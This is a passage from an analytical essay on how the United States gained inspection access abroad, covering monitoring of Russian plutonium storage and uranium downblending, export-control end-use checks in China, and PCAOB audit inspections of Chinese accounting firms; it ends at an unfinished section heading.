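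The Pentagon then offered to pay, on condition that it got access to the plants that prepared and packaged the plutonium. In 1998 Russia had said it lacked the money for this work, and the programme's managers estimated that helping with it and the transport would cost $223 million for 50 tonnes, or about $650 million for 150 tonnes. Hafemeister reports that Russia had rejected the money by the time he wrote, probably to protect classified information. Russia needed the help and had asked for it, so its refusal is strong evidence that it would not sell some things at the prices Washington had in mind.

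Equal treatment had come up in wider talks that began in 1994. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to work on reciprocal inspections of stores holding nuclear material from dismantled warheads, and on exchanges of data about their stockpiles. Russia broke off the talks in late 1995. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist whom Hafemeister cites, blamed Russia's tradition of secrecy, the many American officials who did not want Russians in American facilities, and the lack of any large strategic or financial reward for Moscow.

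In October 1997, the United States and Russia began talks on American access to Mayak, a Russian storage facility that the United States was paying for. Hafemeister thought American officials felt entitled to enter because they were paying, and he urged them to make the arrangements as symmetrical as possible. Russian officials feared that transparency would let the stronger country spy on the weaker one. Letting Russians visit an American storage facility in return might have made access easier to defend in Moscow, but it would not have made Russia any stronger, and Russia had already abandoned a plan for reciprocal visits.

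By February 1999 the negotiators had drafted part of an agreement. The draft allowed American monitors to visit six times a year and copy data from the sensors that tracked containers into the store. Once a year they could choose up to 120 storage shafts at random, about 4 per cent of the total, check the tags on the containers inside and scan one container from each shaft. Except in an emergency, Russia would not remove any material without first agreeing on ways to assure the United States that the material would not be used in weapons.

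That sample would have been a reasonable check on large withdrawals. If Russia had secretly emptied thirty shafts, which might hold about half a tonne of plutonium, the monitors would have had about a 70 per cent chance of choosing at least one of them within a year. But checking that plutonium stayed in the store would not have shown how many warheads Russia had dismantled to fill it.

Congress tried to use the money as leverage by blocking new spending on Mayak for the 1998 budget year until the two governments agreed on transparency. The threat was weak because the United States wanted the plutonium locked away at least as much as Russia did, and abandoning a half-built storage facility would have wasted what it had already spent.

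The store received its first material in July 2006, when outsiders still did not know whether the two governments had agreed on access. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) puts the plutonium there at 25 tonnes, which Russia has promised not to use in weapons. Digges (2004), of the environmental group Bellona, reported that the amount bound for Mayak had been a closely guarded secret because it gave an idea of Russia's nuclear strength. Some of this information was already public, since GAO had published a planned figure of 50 tonnes five years earlier.

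### Uranium for American reactors

Americans gained much more access to the Russian nuclear industry as customers. Under the *Russian-U.S. agreement concerning the disposition of highly enriched uranium* of February 1993, the United States would buy 500 tonnes of uranium from Russian warheads over twenty years. Russia would dilute it first, so that American power stations could use it as fuel. The two governments expected the sales to bring Russia about $12 billion.

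Weapons uranium contains over 90 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, while reactor fuel contains 3 to 5 per cent. Russia diluted the weapons uranium with uranium containing up to 1.5 per cent. If the three concentrations are h for the weapons uranium, b for the diluting uranium and p for the product, each tonne of weapons uranium needs

(h − p) / (p − b)

tonnes of diluting uranium. With h = 90, b = 1.5 and p = 4.5, that is 28.5 tonnes, which makes 29.5 tonnes of product. The actual deliveries fit this well. By the end of 1998, Russia had turned 51 tonnes of weapons uranium, or enough for about 2,040 warheads, into 1,487 tonnes of reactor uranium.

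The United States still needed inspectors, because Russia could have made reactor fuel from ordinary uranium, sold it as diluted weapons material and kept the warheads. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) reports that about a third of the uranium delivered by the end of 1998 had left Russia before monitoring began at the plants concerned. American officials accepted this because they wanted the material out of Russia while they were still negotiating the details.

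The first monitors arrived in February 1996. In October, Russia agreed to stronger measures in return for a $100 million advance against future deliveries. Access was cheap, because the advance gave Russia the money sooner without increasing the total. By February 1998, according to the US Department of Energy, Russia had put 95 per cent of the promised measures into effect.

The monitoring covered four plants in closed cities. Americans could visit each one up to six times a year, for up to five days, after giving 30 working days' notice. From August 1996 they also had a permanent office at Novouralsk in the Urals, and two to four monitors based there could enter the plant every day. They put seals on containers, copied the plant's records and asked for samples from the pipes where the dilution took place. By October 1998 Russian technicians had taken 11 samples while Americans watched,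 and all the results were consistent with weapons-grade uranium going into the mixture.

These methods revealed little about weapons. The monitors were allowed to measure only the concentration of uranium-235. Russian technicians operated the American instruments and recorded the results while the Americans watched. At two plants, the monitors could see uranium metal chips but not the weapon components they were cut from, because the components' shapes were secret. The Department of Energy suggested covering the components so that monitors could watch the cutting. The Mayak plant was interested in a demonstration, but the atomic energy ministry in Moscow had not approved one by 1999.

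The Americans also wanted instruments on the pipes to measure the concentration and flow of uranium continuously, since a sample shows only what is in a pipe when it is taken. Installation at Novouralsk took two years longer than planned. Russia had to license the equipment, and its officials worried about what the United States would do with the data. Even then, the two sides had not agreed on what to do if the instrument readings did not match the plant's records.

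Russia had corresponding rights in the United States. Its monitors could check that American companies turned the uranium into reactor fuel and did not enrich it again for weapons. They could visit a uranium plant at Piketon, Ohio, and five fuel factories. They made seven visits from 1996 to 1998, while the Americans made 50 visits to the Russian plants between February 1996 and March 1999, not counting the daily work at Novouralsk.

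By the definition used here, the uranium purchase therefore involved reciprocal access. But the United States gave up very little by granting the Russians access. It had not made enriched uranium for weapons since 1964 and had no need for more, and the plants on the Russian list were commercial. As at the missile plant in Utah, the Russians benefited mostly from having the right rather than from using it. There is no way to tell whether Moscow would have accepted the American monitors without this right, though the seven visits suggest that it cared at least a little.

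The purchase also had a better payment schedule than Mayak because Russia earned money with each uranium delivery, which gave it a reason to continue for all twenty years. Russia suspended deliveries from August 1998 to March 1999, partly over the price of the natural uranium in the product, but the two sides settled this as a commercial dispute. The last shipment reached the United States in December 2013.

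### What the money could open

American payments for Russian uranium did not get Americans into the four plants where Russia dismantled its warheads. In March 1998 the American energy secretary proposed greater access to dismantlement, and Russian officials replied that this belonged in arms control negotiations. They were willing to sell the uranium and show how they diluted it, but thought access to the warheads had to be agreed between governments with equal obligations. American officials conceded that they would probably need an agreement that let both sides check reductions and exchange classified information.

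Payment also had limits in the security work. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) found that Russia would not give Americans the access they needed to design security improvements, confirm their installation and make sure they worked. As a result, the United States could not help protect substantial parts of Russia's warheads and weapons material. Russia also kept Americans out of many biological laboratories that held dangerous pathogens. In these cases Russia turned down free fences and alarms, which suggests that it placed a high value on keeping Americans out.

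Whether money secured access depended on what the Americans needed to measure as well as on how sensitive the site was. Paying gained them access to the office equipment in Reutov but not to the warhead stores, and it also gained them access to a uranium plant in a closed nuclear city, despite its sensitivity. Russia could admit monitors to the plant because they needed only a percentage, which the equipment could measure without revealing how a bomb was built. At Mayak, the Americans could determine the plutonium's origin only by measuring some of the things Russia was hiding.

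Russia sometimes shared information that it had first kept secret. At Shchuch'ye, where the United States was paying for a plant to destroy nerve gas shells, American engineers needed detailed specifications of the shells so that their machines could open them safely. Russia withheld these despite repeated requests, which helped put the plant's design ten months behind. By January 1999 it had provided enough of them. Russia had already promised to destroy the shells under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it had less reason to protect the shells' design. In 2008 the American agency in charge of nuclear security announced that it had finished improving the protection of a large store of weapons material at the Mayak complex, after a decade of work with Russia (NNSA 2008).

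Reciprocal access had a mixed record at the most sensitive sites. Under START I, Russia let American inspectors count the covered warheads on its missiles while it kept the programme's staff out of its warhead stores. This supports the case for reciprocity, although the START inspectors also had a narrower task. The two governments never agreed on reciprocal inspections of stored warheads or plutonium, partly because American officials did not want to open their own sites.

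### Why Russia ended the original terms

The 1992 agreement had to be renewed from time to time, and in 2006 the two governments extended it to June 2013. In October 2012 Russia announced it would not extend the agreement again on the same terms. Russian officials said the agreement was out of date and their government now spent much more of its own money on this work. They also wanted a more equal legal basis. Under the 1992 terms, Russia had agreed to protect the United States and its contractors from almost all claims over accidents, which was easier to accept when Russia could not pay for the work itself.

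Politics probably contributed too. In September 2012 Russia ordered the American aid agency USAID to leave the country, and accepting American aid at weapons sites had become an awkward reminder of the 1990s. The political and financial motives are difficult to separate, because a richer Russia could more easily refuse aid it resented.

On 14 June 2013 the two governments signed a replacement, a protocol under a 2003 agreement on nuclear clean-up between Russia and several Western countries. The White House's *United States and the Russian Federation Sign New Bilateral Framework* (2013) presents it as building on Nunn–Lugar. Russia preferred the 2003 agreement's liability rules, which included the right to bring claims against individuals who caused damage deliberately. Work on the security of nuclear materials could continue, but Russia took over destroying its missiles and chemical weapons.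 The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* describes many of the Pentagon's projects in Russia as winding down after the old terms expired.

The replacement did not last long in practice. Relations collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and at the end of that year Russia told the United States that it would do without American help at most of its nuclear sites. New START inspections, under which both countries had equal rights, continued until 2020. The comparison suggests that equal rights help access last, but not conclusively, because New START was a binding treaty that also limited American weapons. Russia had nothing similar to lose by giving up aid it could by then afford to replace.

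By then the United States had also stopped offering the money. GAO reported in 2020 that American law generally prohibited the NNSA from paying for nuclear security work in Russia, and that Russia had set conditions for renewed cooperation that the United States was unwilling to meet.

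## American checks on exported technology in China

American funding stopped giving the United States influence in Russia once the Russian government could pay for its own work. In China, the United States has instead offered technology that is hard to buy elsewhere. A company that wants to sell advanced machinery or chips to a Chinese buyer often needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls dual-use exports. Before or after the sale, BIS may want an end-use check, in which an American official visits the buyer to confirm who has the item and what they use it for.

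No public agreement lets Chinese officials make similar checks in the United States, so the access is one-sided. The American checks expose less than a visit to a missile plant would, because most of the buyers are civilian firms, but China still resisted them for years.

### From request to result

A pre-licence check takes place while BIS is considering an application. The officer finds out whether the buyer exists, whether the order fits its business and how likely the buyer is to pass the goods on. A post-shipment verification takes place after delivery, to confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer is keeping to the licence. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, a guide for exporters, notes that BIS can also verify goods that needed no licence.

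The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State can each request a check. Since 2007 BIS has used a scoring system based on the companies, goods and countries involved to help choose its targets. An officer at an American embassy or consulate, or in some countries the host government, then writes to the company, naming the transactions in question and requesting a visit as soon as possible.

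According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Export Controls*, an American exporter applying for a licence to sell controlled goods worth more than $50,000 must ask its customer to get an End-User Statement from China's Ministry of Commerce. The ministry therefore knows about the sale and has endorsed the buyer's account of it before an American official asks to visit.

In October 2007 the ministry also barred Chinese companies and other organisations from hosting foreign officials for interviews or investigations about export controls without its permission. American regulations require a foreign company that receives controlled goods to show its records to BIS on request. A Chinese firm may therefore be unable to comply with both countries' rules if an American officer asks to see its records and the ministry has not permitted the visit.

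Chinese officials can join the visit. When American auditors visited a company in Guangzhou that BIS had already checked in June 2005, the BIS officer from Beijing and officials from the ministry went with them.

At the site, the officer asks to meet someone who knows the business as a whole and someone who knows the particular sale. He looks at invoices, air waybills and customs declarations, and asks to see the item. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), BIS's guidelines required the officer to inspect either the item or the records showing what had happened to it, to confirm its use and that it was at the right address, and to note evasive answers. He had no general right to look around the rest of the factory.

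BIS sorted the results into four groups. "Favourable" meant that the company appeared suitable or reliable at the time of the visit. "Unfavourable" covered broken licence conditions and refusals to meet the officer. A "limited" check omitted some of what the guidelines required. A "not conclusive" check did not settle the main question, for example because the buyer had not yet unpacked the machine.

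### From the 1998 summit to the 2004 letters

American officials spent more than 15 years trying to get China to accept end-use checks. The visits began after President Clinton's summit in Beijing in June 1998. The Commerce Department announced the hundredth check while Norman Mineta was commerce secretary, between July 2000 and January 2001, which implies an average of 40 to 50 a year. Most were on high-performance computers, which can run weapons simulations as well as weather forecasts. Amanda DeBusk, the official in charge of enforcement, called the negotiations "an arduous process" and said there was still much to improve.

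China continued to limit the number and scope of American checks. In April 2004 a Chinese vice minister of commerce and the American under secretary responsible for BIS exchanged letters on a new understanding about end-use visits. Both governments announced the understanding at a trade meeting, alongside arrangements on farm goods and shipping. The Commerce Department's public outline, in *The U.S.-China JCCT* (April 2004), is only a few sentences long. It mentions procedures for the visits and a way to consult about problems, and it presents the understanding as a step toward more high-technology exports.

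The United States classified the understanding, but some of its terms appear in other documents. It let the Americans check a wider range of goods and required an End-User Statement for the shipments concerned. It also seems to have set a deadline for requesting a visit after shipment, since American auditors found cases in which BIS had received the shipping papers too late to request one. The auditors called several of the terms "somewhat restrictive" and put the details in a confidential appendix. The maximum number of visits, if there is one, and the ministry's grounds for refusing a visit are not public.

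The understanding was probably informal rather than a treaty, so either side could drop it, but China had good reason to keep it, because the ministry was protecting a large trade by letting a few dozen visitors a year into commercial premises. In the 2005 budget year, BIS approved licensed exports to China worth $2.4 billion and refused $12.5 million worth, about half a per cent of that amount. Some American firms presumably never applied for licences they expected BIS to refuse, so the refusal figure understates the effect of the controls.

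In July 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2006) proposed requiring the Chinese statements for every licensed sale above $5,000, partly to make visits easier to arrange. The bureau thought that more paperwork from the ministry at the start would mean fewer disputes when inspectors arrived. By 2008 the threshold in force was $50,000.

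### A company's promise and its government's permission

BIS tried this bargain in 2007 with a programme for "validated end-users". A trusted Chinese company could receive certain goods without individual licences if it promised, among other things, to accept visits by American officials. BIS approved the first five companies that October, including the chipmaker Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation.

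The United States had not settled the terms of the visits with the Chinese government. The Chinese ministry banned unauthorised visits the same month. China then asked the Americans to approve no more companies until the two governments agreed on how the visits would work. In March 2008 a senior ministry official told GAO that China would accept visits under the 2004 understanding or under a new agreement written for the programme. BIS asked for one visit under the 2004 terms, and the two sides then agreed to postpone it while they negotiated.

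The 2004 terms required End-User Statements. The new programme was supposed to make these unnecessary, but in April 2008 BIS asked the five companies to get them. Some suppliers decided that ordinary licences were less trouble. By June, only one of the three companies approved to receive chipmaking equipment had got any through the programme.

GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until the two governments agreed on visits and BIS wrote proper procedures. The Commerce Department disagreed, saying the 2004 understanding was enough for the time being. It may have been, since the ministry had not refused outright. But BIS had started allowing exports based on the companies' promises before it had China's consent to visits.

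### What American auditors found

The most detailed public review of the checks dates from 2006 and is part of a wider report on exports to China by the inspectors general of six American agencies (Offices of Inspector General, 2007). The Commerce Department's inspector general thought the 2004 understanding had helped, but found that Chinese cooperation had slowed at times since then. BIS was also missing its own time limits for both kinds of check.

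BIS caused some of its problems itself. In five cases, a licence required a visit after shipment, but BIS staff recorded the requirement in the wrong place, so the tracking system did not include it. Exporters sent in the shipping papers for three of these licences, but the office that requested visits did not receive them until the period allowed under the 2004 understanding had run out. In another 11 cases, exporters sent technical documents that the licence required, but nobody with technical knowledge reviewed them.

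One BIS officer covered mainland China from Beijing and another covered Hong Kong. For three months of the 2005 budget year, a commercial representative handled the visits in China instead. BIS had no reserve of Mandarin-speaking law enforcement agents to replace either officer. A government can slow inspections with little effort when the other side has only one inspector.

Goods could also reach China through Hong Kong without being checked on the mainland. Hong Kong then had easier access to American technology than the mainland, so a buyer could import an item there without a licence and send it across the border. Hong Kong did not restrict American checks, and the inspector general thought BIS should make many more of them there and choose them better. BIS had used several on goods that anyone could lawfully send on to China, a problem the Chinese ministry had not caused.

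GAO looked at chipmaking equipment two years later. From 2002 to 2007, BIS had approved 1,466 licences to send such equipment and materials to China, 903 of which required a check after shipment. GAO learned how many checks had taken place but could not publish the number, because the Commerce Department said it would help smugglers work out what BIS looked for. GAO could say only that the checks "remain limited".

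The condition appeared on about 150 licences a year for this industry alone, and a single officer in Beijing had to cover all the other industries too. BIS seems unlikely to have carried out all the checks it attached to its licences, even where China raised no objection.

### Two periods of sixty days

According to the US government, China allowed no end-use checks for more than two years before October 2022. The US Bureau of Industry and Security could already penalise companies it could not check by putting them on its Unverified List, without finding that they had done anything wrong. An exporter dealing with a listed company cannot use any of the exceptions that let some controlled goods be exported without a licence. Even for goods that need no licence, the exporter must first get a signed statement in which the company confirms its identity and agrees to future checks.

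The Entity List is much harsher. American exporters generally need a licence to send a listed company anything covered by the export regulations, including ordinary goods that would not otherwise need one. In many cases, BIS's default is to refuse the licence.

On 7 October 2022 BIS set a timetable that connected the two lists. According to WTTL (2022), a trade newsletter, if the host government has not let a check happen within 60 days of BIS requesting it, BIS puts the company on the Unverified List. If the host government is still preventing the check after another 60 days, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List. This process can therefore begin about four months after the request, even if the company itself has not refused anything.

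The same day, BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List and removed nine. The additions included Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of memory chips (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). For companies already listed, the second period began at once, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. The Chinese government had until early December to allow the American checks.

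In the year after the announcement, BIS completed more than 130 checks in China by the American count, about three times the yearly rate after the 1998 summit. China received no new right or payment in return. BIS had also announced sweeping new limits on chip sales to China on the same day it set the deadline, so the ministry was allowing more checks while Chinese companies were losing access to American goods.

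Timing is the best, though imperfect, evidence that the threat worked. China's strict pandemic controls would have made factory visits difficult from early 2020, and the government dropped most of these controls in December 2022, so some visits would probably have resumed without any new policy. The claim that there were no checks for two years is also a little hard to reconcile with BIS's removal of nine companies from the list on 7 October, although BIS may have completed their checks shortly beforehand or satisfied itself about them in some other way. But the end of the pandemic does not easily explain why visits rose so far above their earlier level, so the deadline probably explains much of the increase.

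The policy may have worked because it gave Chinese companies a reason to complain to the ministry about delayed visits. Before 2022, the consequences of a delay for China were small and uncertain. Under the timetable, a named Chinese company could lose its American suppliers by a known date if the ministry delayed a visit. Unlike the inspections in Iraq, the visits threatened very little that the host government needed to protect.

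### Punishing a company for its government

The law firm Paul Hastings objected that the new rule let BIS put a company on the Entity List solely because of its government's actions. A company could be listed even if it had kept perfect records and pleaded with the ministry to admit the Americans. It would also find the listing harder to challenge, since the facts behind it would be outside its control.

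Matthew Axelrod, then the head of enforcement at BIS, defended the policy as a way to prevent diversion. If BIS cannot find out where a machine has gone, the risk is the same whether the company or the ministry is to blame. This is a good argument for the Unverified List, because being listed there is not an accusation. It is weaker for the Entity List, because companies on that list need a licence for almost everything on the grounds that BIS considers them a danger to national security or foreign policy. BIS addressed this by amending the rule so that a government's sustained refusal could count as evidence that a company posed a significant risk.

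The policy uses companies as leverage, whatever Axelrod called it. That is unfair to some of them, but BIS had no obvious alternative that would have worked as well. It has no authority over the ministry. Stopping all licensed sales to China would have hurt far more innocent companies, and changing nothing would have meant continuing to license goods that nobody could trace.

BIS could have made the policy fairer by explaining why it listed each company. Torres Trade Law noted that BIS did not say which of the companies added in October 2022 were listed because their government had failed to cooperate. Without that information, a company cannot tell whether it needs to fix its own paperwork or persuade its government to cooperate.

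### What a permitted visit can show

A second objection is that the 130 visits may have revealed little. The company knows that the officer is coming and which sales he will ask about. Chinese officials may be in the room, which could make employees less willing to volunteer anything awkward. The officer sees only one place on one day. A government that must allow visits to avoid a penalty also still has some choice over how much to help.

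How much this matters depends on the goods. A machine for depositing thin films on silicon wafers is large, takes skill to install and is useless without a suitable factory around it, so one that an officer finds installed and running was probably not at a military plant the week before. A box of chips is much easier to move and can be in another city the same day. Even with the machine, an officer can confirm its location more easily than he can find out who its chips are for. The broader reviews that BIS planned for validated end-users would have looked at customer lists for this reason.

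The visits will probably catch a front company with no office or a distributor that cannot say where its stock went, and smugglers often rely on such companies. But a large state-owned firm with real factories and good accountants could pass a check while sending part of its output to the army. The 130 checks are good evidence that inspectors had access, but they don't show how well companies complied, because BIS has not published the results in enough detail to show how many failed.

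### Chip sales and checks in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 timetable remained in use after the change of president. Diaz Trade Law was still telling exporters to expect it after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries in September 2025. According to the Commerce Department's guide to the Chinese market, last revised no earlier than December 2024, BIS has export control officers in seven places worldwide. The guide mentions "officers" in Beijing, in the plural, and gives two telephone numbers, so BIS has apparently added at least one since 2006, when it had only one there. Even three or four would be very few for a country of China's size.

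The public could easily miss a new refusal, because BIS does not announce every request or delay. The first public sign would be a company's name on the Unverified List, possibly with no reason given.

AI chips are now the most valuable goods in question. In December 2025 Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved customers in China. Under the licensing policy BIS published the following month, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they are exported, and the buyer must show that it has adequate security procedures and will not use the chips for military purposes.

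The laboratory test needs no Chinese permission and can confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows. It cannot show where they are a month later, so for that BIS depends on what the buyer reports, its own intelligence or an ordinary end-use check. BIS can request such a check on the H200, as on any other licensed item. A server with eight of the chips costs far more than $50,000, so the usual rules would also involve the Chinese ministry and require its End-User Statement. BIS does not publish individual licences, so a particular sale could carry a stricter condition unknown to outsiders.

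An officer who did visit could count the servers and compare their serial numbers with the invoices, but could not tell by looking at them what they had been computing or for whom. The timetable of two 60-day periods also works poorly for chips, because four months is plenty of time to move them.

Licensing rules for these chips were still changing in 2026. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) describes BIS guidance of 31 May, which confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even when the chips go to their offices in another country. On 16 November BIS added controls on advanced chips and on remote access to computing power in foreign data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Inspectors visiting chips kept outside China need permission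 from someone other than the Chinese ministry.

### Could China check buyers in the United States?

China has most of the same controls on its own exports. Its regulations on dual-use goods, in force since December 2024, let the Ministry of Commerce verify foreign buyers and how they use the goods. If a buyer does not cooperate in time, the ministry can put it on a watch list, and Chinese exporters can then no longer use the simpler forms of licence for sales to it. The watch list is very similar to the American Unverified List.

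China also has a harsher list, its export control list. On 22 June 2026 the ministry added ten American organisations to it, including the drone companies Red Cat Holdings and Teal Drones. People's Daily's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that Chinese exporters may no longer sell them any dual-use goods. In October 2026 the ministry and other agencies announced another round of controls. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists 40 technologies that they proposed to ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI, along with revised procedures for customs officers to hold suspicious shipments.

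China can use all these powers from inside its own territory. The ministry can question a buyer by letter and penalise it for an unsatisfactory answer, and customs officers can stop a shipment at the port. In 2025, foreign companies buying Chinese rare earth metals complained that the ministry wanted production details and photographs of their products and premises before it would grant a licence. Chinese officials can learn a good deal this way, but they would need American permission to inspect the magnets at a factory in Ohio, just as BIS officers need Chinese permission to inspect goods in China.

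The 2004 understanding probably does not give Chinese officers matching access to sites in the United States, since the public descriptions refer only to American exports. China could ask for that access, and it has leverage because many American manufacturers depend on Chinese rare earths. Its commerce ministry could cut off a company's supply if Chinese officers were not admitted within 60 days. Washington would find it difficult to call that illegitimate after setting a similar deadline itself in October 2022.

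The United States would also find Chinese inspections difficult to accept. China wants to keep its dual-use goods out of American weapons, so its officers would want to visit the companies that supply the Pentagon. Such a visit could expose much more than a visit to a Chinese computer company, and the American government would have the same reasons to refuse that it had when it imagined Soviet inspectors in its missile plants. China may prefer to keep collecting photographs. If it demanded visits, the United States might refuse and look for other suppliers, whereas companies that need the metal too much to argue will provide many of the answers in a questionnaire.

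## American inspections of audit firms in China and Hong Kong

Chinese companies need American permission to sell shares in New York. In 2022 the United States used that dependence to get its inspectors access to the files of Chinese accounting firms, which Beijing had denied them for more than a decade.

The inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB inspects the outside auditors that companies listed in the United States must hire to check their accounts. Its inspectors choose some of an audit firm's recent audits and read the work papers, which record what the auditor tested and what evidence it relied on. These can include contracts, bank confirmations and notes of conversations with managers. The inspectors check whether the auditor had enough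 evidence to approve the accounts, but they do not audit the company again.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) estimates that about 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, traded on American exchanges that year. More than 30 firms based in China audited them. American shareholders cannot easily inspect these companies' operations in person, so they rely heavily on the auditors. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that its staff had invented about $300 million of sales.

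### Sovereignty and state secrets

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American stock markets and oversees the PCAOB. The SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* says that more than 50 jurisdictions complied with the board's inspection requirements and only China and Hong Kong did not.

China's objection on grounds of sovereignty was legally strong. Under the *Lotus* rule, no state may send officials to collect evidence in another without permission, and a Chinese securities law that took effect in March 2020 expressly banned foreign regulators from doing so. But the United States was equally entitled to decide who could sell shares on its exchanges. Accounting firms could therefore break one country's law by obeying the other's.

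The secrecy objection is harder to judge, because Chinese officials decide what counts as a state secret and a foreign regulator cannot test their claim about a document without reading it. According to The Accountant, Chinese law requires companies to keep the records of business done in China inside the country, and laws on state secrets and national security further limit what foreigners may see. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the SEC's Chinese counterpart, cited national security when it restricted American access to audit papers. The concern had some basis, since an oil company's audit file might describe its reserves, and a telecoms company's file might describe its government contracts.

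The two sides had tried to compromise before. The PCAOB signed a memorandum of understanding with China's Ministry of Finance in 2013 and began trial inspections in 2016. It soon concluded that China was not giving it enough access, and the trial ended in an impasse.

### Three years to a trading ban

Congress set a deadline for access with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. When the PCAOB finds that a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting or investigating local audit firms, the SEC identifies the listed companies that use those firms. Each company must disclose how much of it a government owns and whether any of its directors belong to the Chinese Communist Party. The original Act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the obstruction lasted three years in a row.

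The PCAOB made its first such finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. It reported that 15 firms there had signed audit reports for 191 listed companies with a combined global market value of about $1.9 trillion. By the end of August 2022, the SEC had identified more than 160 companies. According to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*, these companies could be banned in 2024 if the SEC identified them twice more.

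Like BIS's timetable for end-use checks, the Act punished companies for their government's refusal. But Congress gave the SEC no choice over the ban, whereas BIS kept some choice over whether to list a company. Beijing therefore could not expect to avoid the ban by persuading an official in Washington to wait another year.

China began to give way before it signed an agreement in August 2022. The PCAOB opened three investigations in March and asked for documents, and from April the CSRC helped it get them. The Congressional Research Service thinks the Act probably prompted the agreement. The timing supports this, since China had resisted for more than a decade and the deadline was the obvious new factor.

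China also reduced what later inspections could expose. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, Sinopec, China Life and two other large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Inspectors look at past audits, so they could still examine the companies' old files, but there would be few new ones.

### What the two sides said they had agreed

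The PCAOB, the CSRC and the Ministry of Finance signed the agreement on 26 August 2022. The SEC's *Statement of Protocol* describes a main document and two further protocols, one on inspections and one on investigations. The SEC did not publish the text, reportedly because China asked it not to. It had also kept details of some agreements with other countries private, but the two governments described this one differently.

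The American column below is based on the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), dated 26 August, and the SEC's statements. The Chinese column is based on the CSRC's statements of August and December 2022, as the Congressional Research Service and the law firm Orrick (2022) summarise them.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing audits | The PCAOB alone decides, without consulting China | The two sides hold "thorough communications" to plan the work |
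| Papers | Inspectors see complete files and keep what they need | Chinese regulators obtain the papers and hand them over |
| Interviews | The PCAOB has direct access to everyone involved in the audit | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Sensitive data | Inspectors see everything, some of it on a "view only" basis | Personal and similar data receive special protection |

These accounts may be compatible. Chinese officials can deliver a file that they did not choose, and an American inspector can question an accountant directly while a Chinese official sits in the room. The official's presence may make the accountant answer more cautiously. Officials who deliver the papers could also delay them or remove a page. Work papers refer to one another, so a missing page would often leave a visible gap, but inspectors could not count on noticing every missing page.

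The "view only" procedure is a form of managed access. Inspectors can read the whole document but cannot take away a copy of the sensitive part. This gives inspectors of audit firms nearly everything they need, because they have to judge whether the auditor's evidence was good enough and can usually do that by reading it. Under New START, by contrast, inspectors never saw the warheads they were counting.

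### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (15 December 2022) gives the fullest account of the first inspections. More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November, inspecting KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. According to the South China Morning Post, China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

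Holding the inspections in Hong Kong suited both sides. China avoided having American inspectors at work on the mainland, where pandemic controls would have made visits difficult anyway. The Congressional Research Service had warned that using Hong Kong would keep the inspectors at a distance from the mainland firms and let China control what they received.

The PCAOB deliberately chose from the kinds of audit that China had refused to show in the past, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. It started with three audits at one firm and two at the other, then added one from each firm in which another auditor had signed the final report. The inspectors added an eighth audit after one of the firms disclosed something new on the first day of fieldwork.

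That last addition is good evidence that the Americans controlled the selection, because nobody could have prepared the eighth file weeks ahead. The firms and the Chinese authorities learned of the original choices only after the agreement was signed, about three weeks before the inspectors arrived. A dishonest firm could have improved a file in that time, but auditors must close their files soon after finishing an audit, and rewriting one later is itself a violation.

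The inspectors read thousands of pages and interviewed everyone they asked to see. To test the agreement, they asked to take away documents in two batches, one halfway through the fieldwork and one at the end, and China met both deadlines. Investigators also took formal testimony from witnesses, whose names the PCAOB had given the CSRC on 22 August, four days before the agreement. The CSRC arranged for them to appear, and the last testified on 11 November, as planned.

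The PCAOB said that China had provided everything "without withholding or redacting any information". According to Orrick's summary of the Chinese statement, however, China "tweaked some data with personal information" in the documents. If officials altered the files before the inspectors read them, the PCAOB's claim is wrong. More probably, the Chinese statement refers to special handling of personal data, in which the inspectors read the complete originals but accepted limits on what they could copy. That would fit the "view only" procedure, but only the unpublished text and the files could show which explanation is correct.

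On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 finding. Its inspectors had already noticed many possible deficiencies, about as many and of the same kind as they usually find when first inspecting a country. The final reports, in May 2023, listed serious deficiencies in all four audits inspected at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers.

A deficiency of this kind means that the auditor approved the accounts without enough evidence, though the accounts may still be correct. The result does not represent Chinese audits in general, because the PCAOB had looked for complex and sensitive cases. According to Mayer Brown's *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Audit Firms* (2022), Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, stressed that the December decision concerned access to the firms, not the quality of their audits.

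### The Chinese claim of equal rights

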